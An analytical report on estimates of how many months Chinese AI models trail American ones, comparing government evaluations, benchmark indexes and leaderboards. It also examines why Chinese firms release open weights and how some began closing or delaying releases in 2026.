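The benchmark scores do not support that. GLM-5.2 and V4 both have scores on eight of the same tests. GLM-5.2 was clearly ahead on CTF-Archive-Diamond, with 39% against an estimated 32% for V4. The two models were within about two percentage points of each other on the other seven, including PortBench, where GLM-5.2 scored 42% and V4 scored 44%, a difference well within the margin of error.

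CAISI changed the suite between the two reports. The July version, which has 15 benchmarks, drops ARC-AGI-2, one of the tests on which V4 was furthest behind, and with it the abstract reasoning domain. It adds ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can write working attacks on the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. Part of the apparent gain is therefore probably due to the new suite. The two reports are better read as separate estimates of the gap, eight months and six months, for Chinese models of similar strength than as evidence that China caught up by two months between April and June.

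### Hacking tests by the British and American institutes

The United Kingdom's AI Security Institute has tested the hacking abilities of frontier models since 2023. In July 2026, its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put the best open-weight models four to seven months behind the best closed ones. The study compares open and closed models rather than countries, but the two open models it tested, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, are Chinese, and the closed models they matched are American.

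The lower figure comes from 70 short tasks, such as finding a weakness in a website or breaking a cipher, with five attempts at each. GLM-5.2 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, which were four months older. V4 matched Claude Opus 4.5, which was five months older. Token limits do not seem to explain the result, because each open model still matched the same closed ones when UK AISI repeated the comparison with its full set of 96 tasks and 20 times as many tokens per task.

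The higher figure comes from cyber ranges, UK AISI's term for simulated computer networks that a model tries to attack. One range, "The Last Ones", simulates a 32-step attack on a company network of about 20 machines, which might take a human expert 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far as Claude Opus 4.5, released a little under seven months earlier. V4 did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and had never been at the frontier for hacking, so seven months understates V4's lag on this kind of task. UK AISI gives the ranges less weight because it has only a few of them and cannot tell whether a model gets stuck because it lacks hacking skill or because it loses track of a long task.

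In UK AISI's internal tests of open-weight models released between January and September 2025, the lag had been six to ten months. This is better evidence of catching up than CAISI's two reports, because one institute has followed the same kind of ability over time. But it covers only hacking, and UK AISI warns against drawing conclusions about other abilities. UK AISI also thinks its set-up slightly underestimates what open models can do, since it made no special effort to get the best out of them.

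CAISI independently found that GLM-5.2 matched Claude Opus 4.6, the best model of February, in hacking ability, so both institutes estimate a lag of about four months on at least one set of tests. A lag of four months can still mean a large gap in ability, because in April 2026 Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made some of the largest jumps in hacking ability that UK AISI has recorded. On CAISI's CTF-Archive-Diamond, GLM-5.2 solved 39% of the challenges in June, little more than half as many as GPT-5.5, which was already on the market and solved 71%.

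Kimi K3 narrowed that difference a little. UK AISI and CAISI's *Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found that it reached step 17 of "The Last Ones" on average. GLM-5.2 had reached step 11, and the leading American models averaged 28.5. Kimi K3 completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts, while the two most reliable American models did so in six and seven. On ExploitBench, it never ran code of its own choosing on the target, which is the most serious kind of attack. The best American models did so in 20 of 41 cases on average.

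The institutes tested the American models with some of their safeguards switched off, so the results show what the laboratories have built rather than what ordinary customers can get. They gave no estimate of how many months Kimi K3 lags behind. Its overall hacking score is based only on ExploitBench, and because the assessment covers only hacking, it doesn't change CAISI's July estimate for general capability.

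### Artificial Analysis and its changing scale

Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index combines nine sets of tests using hand-chosen weights, without adjusting for the difficulty of each test. scaling01 considers it a good measure of everyday usefulness but a poor measure of general ability.

The index has tended to give small lags. When Zhipu released GLM-5.2 in June 2026, it scored 51, against 56 for Claude Opus 4.8 and 55 for GPT-5.5, according to *Top Agentic Performance, Low Cost*, an article in DeepLearning.AI's newsletter. Hindustan Times noted that a comparable Western model had come out about four months earlier. For Kimi K3 in July, scaling01 calculated a lag of 1.2 to 1.6 months on this index, or 2.9 months on the fitted trend. Both estimates are less than half the lag scaling01 calculated for Kimi K3 from Epoch's index.

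In late November, Tom's Hardware listed Claude Fable 5.2 in first place with 65 points and Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro as the best Chinese model with 47, with models from OpenAI, Google and Meta in between. This 18-point gap can't be directly compared with the gap of a few points in June, because Artificial Analysis had changed its method in the weeks before and the old and new scores are on different scales. GLM-5.3 scores 32 on version 5.0.1 of the index, although it is an improved version of the model that scored 51 in June.

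The new tests account for some of the wider gap. Tom's Hardware observes that Chinese models fell slightly further behind on the added benchmarks, including one that measures how often a model makes things up. The American flagship models released in November also account for some of the gap, and the two effects are hard to separate. The 18-point difference is a fair comparison of the two models within the new version. Converting it into a time lag would require knowing when an American model first scored 47 on that same version.

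Tom's Hardware also warns that Chinese models could fall up to nine months behind because of tighter rules on chips and on learning from American models. No test has yet measured a lag that large for a model released in the second half of 2026.

### The estimates by date

The table lists lags in the backward-looking sense wherever the source allows it. The rows cover different models and abilities, so they do not form a time series, and a fall from one row to the next may only mean that the tests were easier. The 2026 figures of eight months or more all come from suites in which private tests played a large part, while the lowest figures come from the Artificial Analysis index.

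| Source | Date | What it compares | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK AISI | Models of January to September 2025 | Open and closed models, hacking | 6 to 10 |
| Epoch AI | Data to December 2025 | Best Chinese and American models since 2023, ECI | 7 on average, range 4 to 14 |
| CAISI | 1 May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro, five domains | About 8 |
| Tveit Ihle, in Hindustan Times | Before mid-June 2026 | Chinese and American models | 4 to 6 on public tests, 8 to 10 on private ones |
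| Artificial Analysis, in Hindustan Times | June 2026 | GLM-5.2, Intelligence Index | About 4 |
| CAISI | 8 July 2026 | GLM-5.2, four domains | About 6 overall, about 4 for hacking |
| UK AISI | July 2026 | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, hacking | 4 to 7 |
| scaling01 | July 2026 | Kimi K3, preliminary ECI score | 4.4 to 5.3 (trend 6.1) |
| scaling01 | July 2026 | Kimi K3, Artificial Analysis index | 1.2 to 1.6 (trend 2.9) |
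| Epoch AI, in Tom's Hardware | Reported late November 2026 | GLM-5.3 and Claude Opus 5.5 | 6 to 7, method not given |

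## Why leaderboards and company claims show a smaller gap

Epoch AI and CAISI give the gap in months, while news reports often give it as a small percentage, such as 6% in July 2026 and 3% in October. The most quoted figure, 2.7%, comes from Stanford University's Institute for Human-Centered AI, whose *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) concludes that the performance gap between American and Chinese models "has effectively closed". Rogelberg (2026) reported the finding in Fortune in April, in *China has ‘nearly erased’ America’s lead in AI*. Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* shows that by June it had become part of the debate over American safety rules.

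### What Stanford's 2.7% means

The 2.7% gap comes from Arena, a website where users enter a prompt, see answers from two anonymous models, and vote for the better one. Arena turns thousands of these votes into Elo ratings, a system borrowed from chess. In March 2026 the highest-rated American model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, had 1,503 points and the highest-rated Chinese model, ByteDance's Dola-Seed-2.0 Preview, had 1,464. The 39-point difference is 2.7% of the lower rating.

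A percentage gap between Elo ratings has no meaning, because the scale's zero point is arbitrary. Arena could shrink the gap to 1.6% by adding 1,000 points to every model's rating, or widen it to 8.4% by subtracting 1,000, without changing the votes or the ranking.

The 39 points do mean something. Elo ratings predict how often the higher-rated model wins, and the prediction depends only on the difference *d* between the two ratings:

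share of votes = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

A 39-point lead corresponds to an expected win rate of 1/(1 + 10^(−39/400)), or about 55.6%. Leaving ties aside, Claude would win about 56 of every 100 votes against the ByteDance model.

Whether 56 to 44 counts as "closed" is a matter of judgement, and Stanford HAI judges two similar cases differently. In the same month, the best closed model led the best open-weight model by 49 points, which corresponds to 57.0% of votes. The chapter says that gap "reopened", because it had been only 7 points in August 2024. But on Stanford's own figures, the American lead over China also shrank a great deal between 2023 and February 2025, when DeepSeek-R1 was 5 points behind OpenAI's o1. It then grew to 39 points over the next 13 months, with ups and downs on the way.

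### What voters miss

Many prompts are easy enough for both models to answer well, so the vote depends on taste. If four prompts in five were like this and votes on them split evenly, the leader would have to win 78% of the votes on the remaining fifth to get 55.6% overall. The four-in-five figure is invented, but easy prompts pull the result towards 50% however far apart the models are on hard ones. In May 2023, GPT-4 led the best open-weight model of the day, the 13-billion-parameter Vicuna, by 174 points, which corresponds to only 73% of votes.

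Voters also reward things other than correctness. Stanford HAI lists answer order, length and style as possible sources of bias. The ratings it used include a correction for style, which helps, but no correction can account for the mistakes voters miss in proofs or programs they haven't checked.

Reliability over a long task is even harder to judge from single answers. If one model gets each step of a job right 99% of the time and another 98%, hardly anyone would notice the difference in one exchange. But in a job of 50 steps that all have to succeed, with no chance to correct a mistake, the first model would finish 61% of the time and the second 36%.

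Developers can also adapt their models to Arena. Singh and colleagues (2025), cited by Stanford HAI, argue that a company can test several variants privately and keep the one voters like best. They also show that training on Arena-style data improves performance on Arena-based tests. There is no obvious reason why this should help Chinese companies more than American ones. Stanford HAI gives the American example of Meta, which critics accused of using specialised variants of Llama 4 to improve its rankings, and possibly of training it on test questions. Meta disputed this.

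### Bloomberg Intelligence's 6% and 3%

Bloomberg Intelligence, the research arm of the financial news company, publishes its own percentage estimates of the gap. The Next Web's *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* reported a gap of 6% in June 2026, down from 9% in May and an average of 10% to 15% over the previous 12 months. In October, China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put the gap at around 3%.

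China Daily does not name the test behind the 3%, but The Straits Times' *US lead in AI over China narrows after DeepSeek gains* identifies it as LiveBench. DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash scored 81.1 on it in September, 2.3 points below the top score of 83.4. That gap is just under 3% of the top score, which ABC Color's *China redujo "drásticamente" la ventaja de EE.UU. en IA* (2026) attributes to Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1. The 6% almost certainly comes from the same calculation, since the October report continues the same series and repeats the 9% for May.

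China Daily also quotes Stanford's 2.7%. One of the two figures is a ratio of Elo ratings, which come from votes, and the other is a ratio of test scores. It is a coincidence that both are close to 3%, so neither confirms the other.

A percentage difference is at least meaningful on LiveBench, because a model that gets nothing right scores zero, but it can still mislead. V4.1-Flash scored about 3% less than Fable 5.1, but it also lost 14% more points (18.9 against 16.6). The first figure sounds smaller because both models are close to the maximum score of 100, which also leaves the leader little room to extend its lead.

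To keep models from learning the answers in advance, LiveBench's designers replace about a sixth of the questions every month, drawing on recent mathematics competitions, research papers and news articles, according to *Position* (2026), a paper on the evidence for claims of record performance. Memorised answers are therefore unlikely to be the main reason for the small gap. The type of question is a more likely reason. *LiveBench* (2024), the paper that introduced the benchmark, explains that every question has an objectively correct answer, so that a program can mark it. Reinforcement learning needs tasks of this kind, so any laboratory with enough practice problems can train for them.

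The percentages also compare only the best model from each country. DeepSeek's model came sixth, and three of the top 15 models were Chinese. Robert Lea, who wrote the Bloomberg Intelligence reports, cautioned in October that such rankings shift, and his figure had fallen by a third between May and June.

### How a developer's choice of tests changes the gap

A developer that publishes its own results decides which tests to include, which rivals to compare itself with, and how long its model may think about each question. DeepSeek's technical paper on V4, released in preview in April 2026, contains the material for several different gaps:

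| Type of test | Result reported for V4 Pro | What it implies about the lag |
|---|---|---|
| Long documents, academic benchmarks | Ahead of Gemini 3.1 Pro | None against that model |
| Standard reasoning benchmarks | Ahead of GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, slightly behind GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro | 3 to 6 months, by DeepSeek's estimate |
| DeepSeek's internal agentic tests | Ahead of Claude Sonnet 4.5, close to Claude Opus 4.5 | At least 5 months |

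The famous estimate is in the middle row. According to *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the reasoning results suggest that the model "trails state-of-the-art frontier models by approximately 3 to 6 months". This estimate covers only reasoning, and V4 achieved those results in its maximum-effort mode, which uses the most tokens per question.

Within those limits, DeepSeek's estimate does not overstate V4's performance. V4 did better than GPT-5.2, released in December 2025, so it was at most about four and a half months behind on these tests in late April, and DeepSeek could have published a lower range. CAISI's estimate of eight months is higher mainly because its tests included hacking, long programming tasks and unpublished questions, not because DeepSeek misreported its results.

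Outsiders have applied DeepSeek's estimate to more than it covers. In *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry* (Council on Foreign Relations, 2026), the technology specialist Chris McGuire treats it as an admission about the whole model and calls it "broadly consistent" with an American lead of seven months. Seven months is outside DeepSeek's range, though it would fit the agentic results. McGuire wants tighter export controls and argues that V4 shows the existing ones are working, so a steady seven-month lead suits his argument.

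The age of a test matters too. Once its questions are public, they can end up in the text that developers collect for training, a problem known as contamination. A model that has seen the questions may remember answers it could not have worked out. This narrows the gap even when both sides' models are equally contaminated. Suppose two models would score 80% and 60% without contamination, but both have memorised the answers to the same randomly chosen 40% of the questions. They now score 88% and 76%, so the gap shrinks from 20 points to 12.

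Contamination would explain why CAISI and Tveit Ihle both found Chinese models further behind on unpublished tests, but so would legitimate training for the published ones. A laboratory that knows which benchmarks customers and investors look at will train its model in the skills those benchmarks require, without seeing the questions. The model does improve at those skills, but its score then predicts its other abilities less well.

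### Kimi K3

The launch of Moonshot's Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 shows how quickly good results can lead to a claim that the gap is gone. Moonshot published scores on 35 benchmarks, and by scaling01's count, K3 beat Claude Opus 4.8 on 30 of them, GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 and Claude Fable 5 on 12. Anthropic had launched Opus 4.8 only seven weeks earlier and Fable 5 five weeks earlier, and OpenAI had launched GPT-5.6 Sol the week before.

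Independent rankings seemed to confirm the result. K3 entered Arena's leaderboard for front-end code, where users vote on web pages built by models, in first place. It also ranked above Opus 4.8 on Arena's general text leaderboard and third on Artificial Analysis's index. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* said that "America's commanding lead in advanced AI is gone" and suggested that the six-to-twelve-month lead American policymakers had relied on might have collapsed. Technology shares were already falling, and the release added to the selling, according to MarketWatch's *Meet Kimi K3, the newest Chinese AI model haunting Silicon Valley*.

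Moonshot AI had claimed less than this in its launch post, *Kimi K3* (2026), which said that K3's overall performance "still trails" Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. On launch day, Axios' *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (2026) warned that early benchmarks and viral demonstrations might overstate how reliably K3 did real work. Nobody outside Moonshot could yet run the model independently, because the company was holding back the weights until 27 July.

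The mix of Moonshot's 35 benchmarks explains part of the enthusiasm. Twelve tested vision, twelve agentic work, eight coding, and three knowledge and reasoning. scaling01 found no tests of hacking, biology, chemistry or long documents, no serious mathematics, and nothing on how many tokens K3 needed to answer. Counting wins also gives more weight to the categories with the most tests. A model that won all twelve vision tests would need only six of the other 23 for a majority.

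K3 looked weaker on broader measures. It did poorly on Epoch's difficult mathematics test and on the British and American institutes' hacking tests, two subjects missing from Moonshot's list, and scaling01 put its overall lag at about five months. That estimate relies partly on scores that Moonshot itself reported, so if those scores were too generous, the true lag would be longer. scaling01 had first used K3's Artificial Analysis score to predict a score of 158.3 on Epoch's index, but the later estimate from the benchmarks was 155.5. The 2.8-point difference equals more than two months of progress at the frontier's recent pace, although 155.5 was still within the prediction's margin of error.

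The result was also not especially new, though the press treated it as sudden. Artificial Analysis' *State of AI China Q2 2025 Highlights* (2025) had already put the American lead at less than three months, a year before K3. In July 2026, scaling01's trend lines for the same company's index put it at 2.9 months. The index had changed in between, so the two figures are not strictly comparable, but they suggest Chinese models had been close behind on this kind of test for some time.

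### Where Chinese models are nearly level

These rankings measure performance on tasks that many people use AI for. Arena's voters ask what they would ordinarily ask a chatbot, and in March they preferred the Chinese model's answer 44% of the time. In July, users who compared web pages preferred K3's to any American model's. scaling01 rejects the claim that China has caught up overall but accepts that K3's coding is comparable to that of the best American models. K3 and Fable 5 were both at the top of KernelBench, which tests whether a model can write fast low-level code for graphics chips. Such code makes AI experiments cheaper to run, so the skill is useful to laboratories as well as ordinary programmers.

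Chinese models are near parity with American ones on some kinds of coding but not others. Exame's *Modelos chineses reduzem distância para os EUA ao menor nível histórico* (2026) reports that Zhipu's GLM-5.2 scores 81.0 on command-line tasks, against 85.0 for Claude Opus 4.8, but only 13.0 against 26.0 on long programming projects. A company that wants routine scripts might never notice the difference, but the American model would succeed about twice as often on whole projects.

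Some Chinese experts describe the position similarly. Yu Xiaohui, a former president of the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, told China Daily that Chinese models were "broadly comparable" with the leading foreign ones in basic capabilities and sometimes better in Chinese. He said they were weaker at demanding reasoning and at using tools.

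## Why Chinese firms release open weights, and when they stop

Anyone can download most of the Chinese models that come close to American ones on everyday tasks. They were expensive to train, so it is not obvious why their makers give them away. In 2026 several Chinese companies kept new models closed or began to delay releasing their weights.

### Open source, open weights and closed services

In ordinary software, open source means that anyone may read, change and redistribute the source code. Weights are not source code, and a person who has only the weights cannot rebuild the model. The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the usual definition of open source, decided in 2024 that the developer of an open-source AI system must release the weights, the training code and enough information about the data for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system. The OLMo models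 from the Allen Institute for AI, an American non-profit, meet that test. The leading Chinese models do not, although their makers and much of the press call them open source.

The MIT licence of DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash lets a company alter the model and sell access to it without paying DeepSeek. That company's main duty is to pass on the copyright notice and licence text. An American cloud provider can therefore sell DeepSeek's own model in competition with DeepSeek.

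DeepSeek's licence terms used to be stricter. Epoch AI lists DeepSeek-V3, from December 2024, as "restricted use" and the R1 models that followed as unrestricted. ConductAtlas' *DeepSeek Open Source License*, a machine-written summary of the company's licence, mentions bans on using the model to harm minors or to automate decisions that affect people's legal rights. Anyone who passes the model on must bind the next user to the same bans.

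| Type of release | What outsiders get | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Open source in the strict sense | Weights, training code and a full account of the data | OLMo |
| Open weights, permissive licence | Weights, for almost any use | DeepSeek V4.1-Flash |
| Open weights, restricted licence | Weights, with conditions for some users | Kimi K3.1 Pro |
| Closed service | Answers from the developer's or a partner's servers | Qwen4-Max |

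### The open-closed gap is not the national gap

Epoch AI's four-month lag, for January to late May 2026, compares the best open-weight model from any country with the best closed one. Its October 2025 study found an average of three months, but the difference is only weak evidence that the lag has widened slightly. The more exact figure in the 2025 study was 3.5 months, and four months is well inside its 90% interval of 1.1 to 5.3. Epoch AI also changed its method. In 2025 it measured how long open models had needed to reach each capability score, then averaged over the scores. In 2026 it calculated the lag on each day and averaged over the days.

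Both figures are lower than Epoch's seven-month average for China, partly because Meta, an American company, published the weights of Llama 3.1-405B in July 2024. Epoch rated it level with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the best closed model at the time, so the open-closed gap was zero until OpenAI released o1-mini seven weeks later. Alibaba's Qwen2-72B, released in June 2024, scored 2.6 points lower than Llama.

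That explanation no longer worked by January 2026, when the best open model, first DeepSeek-V3.2 and then Kimi K2.5, was also the best Chinese model. From then on, most of the difference comes from the method. K2.5 scored slightly lower than GPT-5, which had come out 5.7 months earlier. Epoch's lenient test could still count the two as level, because their margins of error overlap so much. It would then measure the lag from the day a significantly better model replaced GPT-5 at the top. If that model was Gemini 3 Pro, released on 18 November 2025, K2.5 was only 2.3 months behind at release.

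If China's best model is closed, as Qwen4-Max is, China may be closer to the American frontier than open-weight models are.

*Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) argues that open models take half as long to catch up with each new type of closed model. In its tests, DeepSeek's updated R1 matched OpenAI's first reasoning model after 8.5 months, and Kimi K2.6 passed Claude Opus 4.5, the paper's starting point for agentic models, after 4.8 months. The halving depends on that starting point. GPT-5.2 came out less than three weeks after Opus 4.5 and scored higher on the same tests, and an open model took six months to pass it. With GPT-5.2 as the starting point, the catch-up time fell by about 30%. In September 2026, Mozilla, the maker of the Firefox browser, estimated that open models lag by three to six months, according to Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions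 are under threat*.

### What a firm gains by giving a model away

Access to foreign customers is probably the most important motive. Soon after DeepSeek's app became famous, Italy, Taiwan, Australia and South Korea blocked it or barred it from government devices, and NASA and the US Navy told their staff not to use it, according to CSIS's *Delving into the Dangers of DeepSeek*. Open weights avoid part of this problem because customers can use the model without sending their data to a Chinese server. One Interconnects writer, for example, tends to run open models through Fireworks and Baseten, two American hosting firms.

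Foreign hosts also supply their own chips. The essay *American AI is locked down and proprietary. It's losing* argues that export controls and data rules leave Chinese companies with enough computing power to train models but not enough to serve the whole world as OpenAI does. But the host collects the customer's money, which is presumably why Moonshot requires a separate agreement from large companies that sell access to Kimi K3.1 Pro.

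Selling cloud capacity is another common explanation, but it fits the facts less well. AI Proem's *Inside China's AI Monetization Engine*, a newsletter article based mostly on unnamed investors and laboratory staff, gives the rule of thumb that a firm with computing power wants everything open, because customers who get the model free will spend their money on machines to run it, while a firm with cash wants everything behind an API. Alibaba offers its best model only on its own platforms, although it should be the clearest case for openness. It sells cloud services, and its chief executive, Eddie Wu, wants 20 gigawatts of data centres by 2032, according to The Straits Times' *Alibaba unveils new flagship AI model in riposte to US rivals*. Moonshot publishes its best model even though it rents the computing power it trains on.

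Alibaba's smaller open models make more sense as advertising. Programmers who get used to a free Qwen model may later pay for the large one, but they can run the free one as easily on Amazon's servers as on Alibaba's.

Open weights also push prices down. When several hosts sell the same model, competition drives its price towards the cost of running it, and developers of closed models have to justify charging more. Fortune's *Has the AI race shifted from U.S. vs. China to open vs. closed?* (2026) reports that in the summer of 2026, DeepSeek's V4 Flash cost 60% less per task than OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna, even after OpenAI had cut Luna's price by 80%, and scored one point lower on the Artificial Analysis index. Some American commentators call this "dumping", an attempt to drive American laboratories out of business with cheap models.

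Low prices are poor evidence that Chinese laboratories intend to ruin their competitors. AI Proem reports that Zhipu and other Chinese laboratories were raising prices in the spring of 2026 because demand exceeded their supply of chips. A company trying to drive out rivals with low prices would be unlikely to raise them. Even after the increases, Zhipu's GLM-5.1 cost about 70% less per output token than Claude Sonnet 4.6, Anthropic's mid-sized model.

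The evidence that openness attracts researchers is thinner. In a document about its models, DeepSeek calls itself a research team "adhering to an open-source approach" and says it wants to promote technological inclusivity. A company would say that in any case, but DeepSeek has also published the weights of its main models. A second-hand account in AI Proem is more telling. Lin Junyang, who led Alibaba's Qwen team, reportedly left after disagreeing with Wu, who wanted to make more money from the models, while Lin believed in open source. This is only one case, but if the account is right, openness had helped Alibaba keep at least one important researcher.

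Government encouragement has been mostly verbal. According to ChinaTalk's *China's AI Companies Are Going Closed Source*, officials began to praise open source after companies had already succeeded with it, and funding never arrived. When Xi Jinping spoke about open source at a conference in Shanghai in July 2026, several newspapers concluded that he had endorsed open-source AI models, but The Strategist's *Some Chinese AI will go closed-source, but not all* points out that he did not specifically do so. Xi also called for better measures against loss of control, as Tech Policy Press' *Will China Crack Down on Open Weight Models?* notes. The same article observes that Beijing could stop companies from releasing weights. It had not done so, which shows at least tolerance, and official praise may make it awkward for a company to go fully closed-source.

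### American open-weight models

American companies also publish weights, but seldom those of their best models. OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b on 5 August 2025, two days before GPT-5. The open model scores 140.8 on Epoch's index, more than nine points below GPT-5, so few customers who needed GPT-5 would have settled for the free model. It also scores five points below an open Qwen3 model that Alibaba had released eleven days earlier, although Epoch estimates that the two used almost the same amount of training computation. The margin of error for gpt-oss is wide enough that the true difference could be much smaller.

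Google DeepMind does something similar with its Gemma models. Gemma 4, released in April 2026, has 31 billion parameters in the version Epoch lists, a small fraction of the number in a flagship Chinese model.

Meta is the one large American developer that used to publish its best models, but Muse Spark, which succeeded the open Llama models in April 2026, is closed. It scores 155.1 on Epoch's index, 3.5 points more than Kimi K2.6, a leading open model released twelve days later. In August, Meta published the weights of another model, Muse Glimmer, and its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, called for lower American barriers to open models, Hindustan Times reported. Meta now releases both open and closed models, much as Alibaba does.

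OpenAI and Anthropic have less to gain from releasing the weights of their flagship models. Customers already trust them enough to send data to their servers, and the companies would be giving away the product that brings in most of their revenue.

### How Chinese firms began to close and delay

Alibaba started keeping models closed earlier than many reports suggest. In January 2025, it offered Qwen2.5-Max only through an API. Hwang notes in the Korean outlet DigitalToday that the company has also kept its first trillion-parameter model, from September 2025, proprietary. Both models were closed before Qwen4-Max, although Stan contrasts the closed Qwen4-Max with earlier Qwen flagships.

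The trend toward closed models became obvious in the spring of 2026. Within about a week, Alibaba launched Qwen3.6-Plus and Qwen3.5-Omni as closed services, and Zhipu said that GLM-5-Turbo would be closed. Qwen3.5-Omni, which handles text, sound, images and video, replaced an open-weight model. ChinaTalk adds that ByteDance's Seedance 2.0 and Kling 3.0, from the video company Kuaishou, were also closed, as were the leading language models from Tencent and the search company Baidu. It attributes the closures to the companies' need for revenue, and expected open releases to continue mainly at firms slightly behind China's leading developers.

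That forecast was too pessimistic about open models. DeepSeek published V4 within weeks, Zhipu published GLM-5.2 in June and Moonshot published Kimi K3 in July, all among China's best models. Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026) reported that an open Tencent model was by then one of the five most used on OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models. Tencent, which had moved in the opposite direction from Alibaba, published Hy4 in November.

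From August, delays became more common than outright closure, and companies gave safety as the reason. Zhipu first offered GLM-5.3 to subscribers of its coding service and planned to release the weights two weeks later. It said the model was much better at finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities, so selected security partners would test it before wider release. Ding and Anderson report in *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban* that Zhipu published the weights that month, after conducting security reviews and warning organisations about weaknesses in their systems. Moonshot and Tencent reduced the offensive hacking abilities of Kimi K3.1 Pro and Hy4, respectively, before releasing them.

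A two-week delay is a minor commercial restriction. Moonshot has usually left about six months between major releases, so customers can still get the weights for more than nine-tenths of the time a model is the company's flagship.

Alibaba's reason for keeping Qwen4-Max closed is less clear, but revenue is probably the main one. Ding and Anderson treat the closure as part of the response to security fears, but Alibaba had been closing its largest models since well before those fears became prominent. According to Mint's *Alibaba launches Qwen4-Max AI model*, the company had also filtered material on offensive hacking out of some of the training data. That should have made the model safer to publish.

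The Chinese government may soon restrict open releases. In July, Shen (2026) reported in *China's AI rise is powered by open-weight models* that policy analysts thought the rules might be about to change. In October, China's commerce ministry proposed an export ban on AI tools that can attack critical infrastructure, government networks or military targets. The draft could also limit the use of "world-leading" language models abroad. A strict limit would affect open releases most, because a company can refuse foreign customers for a closed service but cannot keep published weights inside China.

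### DeepSeek's conditions for publishing weights

On 3 December 2026, DeepSeek published a risk policy that covers four dangers: cyberattacks, chemical and biological threats, harmful manipulation, and loss of control. The company will place each new model at one of three levels in each area. 刘 (2026), in *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核*, describes them as follows:

| Level | The model's ability in the area | Condition for publishing the weights |
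|---|---|---|
| L1 | Below the strongest open-weight model | Passes the applicable safety assessment |
| L2 | At least equal to the strongest open-weight model, but below the best closed ones | Further risk analysis, strict safeguards and approval by an ethics committee |
| L3 | At least equal to the best closed models | Committee approval, and evidence of an ample margin of safety |

Before publishing a model's weights, DeepSeek will test the model without the filters that protect its online service, since those filters do not come with the weights. It will decide separately whether to release the weights and whether to offer the model on its own service, so it could sell access to a model that nobody can download. DeepSeek's ethics committee has at least seven members from its own management and teams, with outside experts only when the company thinks it needs them.

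DeepSeek says it remains committed to open weights. Exame's *IA chinesa pode barrar o download de suas tecnologias mais avançadas* (2026) points out that the policy does not close any particular model. How much difference the policy makes will depend on a committee that answers to the company.

### Whether one open firm can keep the others open

AI Proem's sources, citing game theory, doubt that Chinese firms will ever stop releasing open weights entirely. If there are only two competitors, both do best by keeping their models closed, but with three or more, one of them can always publish its model to deny the others their profits. As long as one leading laboratory does this, they argue, the rest cannot stay closed for good.

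Suppose a closed model costs $2 per million tokens to run and sells for $10, a margin of $8. A rival then releases the weights of a model that is nearly as good, and hosting companies sell access to it for $2.50. If customers think the closed model is worth $1 more, its developer can charge $3.50, and the margin falls to $1.50. Keeping the model closed still earns some money, but the developer must weigh that smaller sum against the foreign users and goodwill it gives up.

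This works only if the open model is nearly as good, which is often the case among Chinese companies. In Alibaba's own tests, Qwen4-Max scored 75.7 on a programming benchmark and the open Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 75.5, according to TecAdmin's *Qwen4-Max Released*. Alibaba charges $4.50 per million output tokens, about a ninth of what OpenAI charges for its newest model. That low price is consistent with pressure from open competitors, although TecAdmin also credits the model's efficient design. OpenAI's price suggests that open models put much less pressure on a company with a clear lead.

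Open models also need someone willing to fund them year after year. Having many competitors helps, because a firm with few paying customers loses little by publishing, but it does not guarantee funding. *China’s AI Model Race Is Just Getting More Crowded*, in The Information, reports that three big companies from elsewhere in the technology industry have started developing their own models. *DeepSeek Raises $12B+, Manus Lands $500M After Its Meta Split* (Peng, 2026) reports that DeepSeek, the most obvious candidate to keep funding open models, was raising at least $12 billion in October 2026. The money will help DeepSeek stay open for a while, but its investors, including Tencent, may eventually want a return that free downloads cannot provide. Even a very rich company can stop publishing its best work, as Meta did with Muse Spark.

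The weakest premise is that a company will always be free to publish its weights. A government ban would apply to every Chinese laboratory, so no competitor could keep publishing. Safety policies such as DeepSeek's could have a similar effect, because they are strictest for the most capable models, which would put the most pressure on closed competitors' prices.

DeepSeek's levels also depend on what other companies publish. If Moonshot released an open model with stronger hacking abilities than any previous open model, DeepSeek's next model might count as L1 in that area instead of L2, with no change to the model itself. Moonshot's release would then make it easier for DeepSeek to release its own model.

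## How widely Chinese open models are used, and what use gives back

A laboratory that publishes its weights gives up income from everyone who runs the model elsewhere. A common argument is that the laboratory gains more than it loses, because wide use leads to better models. How widely Chinese open models are used depends on what one counts. The House Homeland Security Committee and House Select Committee on China (2026) concluded in November that Chinese open-weight models are already common across the American economy, but that much of the use is hard to track.

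| Measure | What it counts | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Downloads | Requests for a model's files | Whether anybody runs the model, and how much |
| Derived models | Adapted versions that somebody has published | Versions that companies keep to themselves |
| Tokens served | Text that passes through a particular service | Direct sales by developers, and private servers |
| Revenue | Money that reaches the developer | Free use, and the earnings of other firms that host the model |

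### Downloads and derived models

Most download figures come from Hugging Face, an American website where developers publish and download models. *Two Loops* (Luong, 2026), a paper for the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, reports that Chinese models overtook American ones in total downloads there in August 2025. A 2026 Bloomberg Businessweek survey, published in Spanish by El Financiero, put the Chinese share of generative model downloads at 41.4%, five percentage points above the American share.

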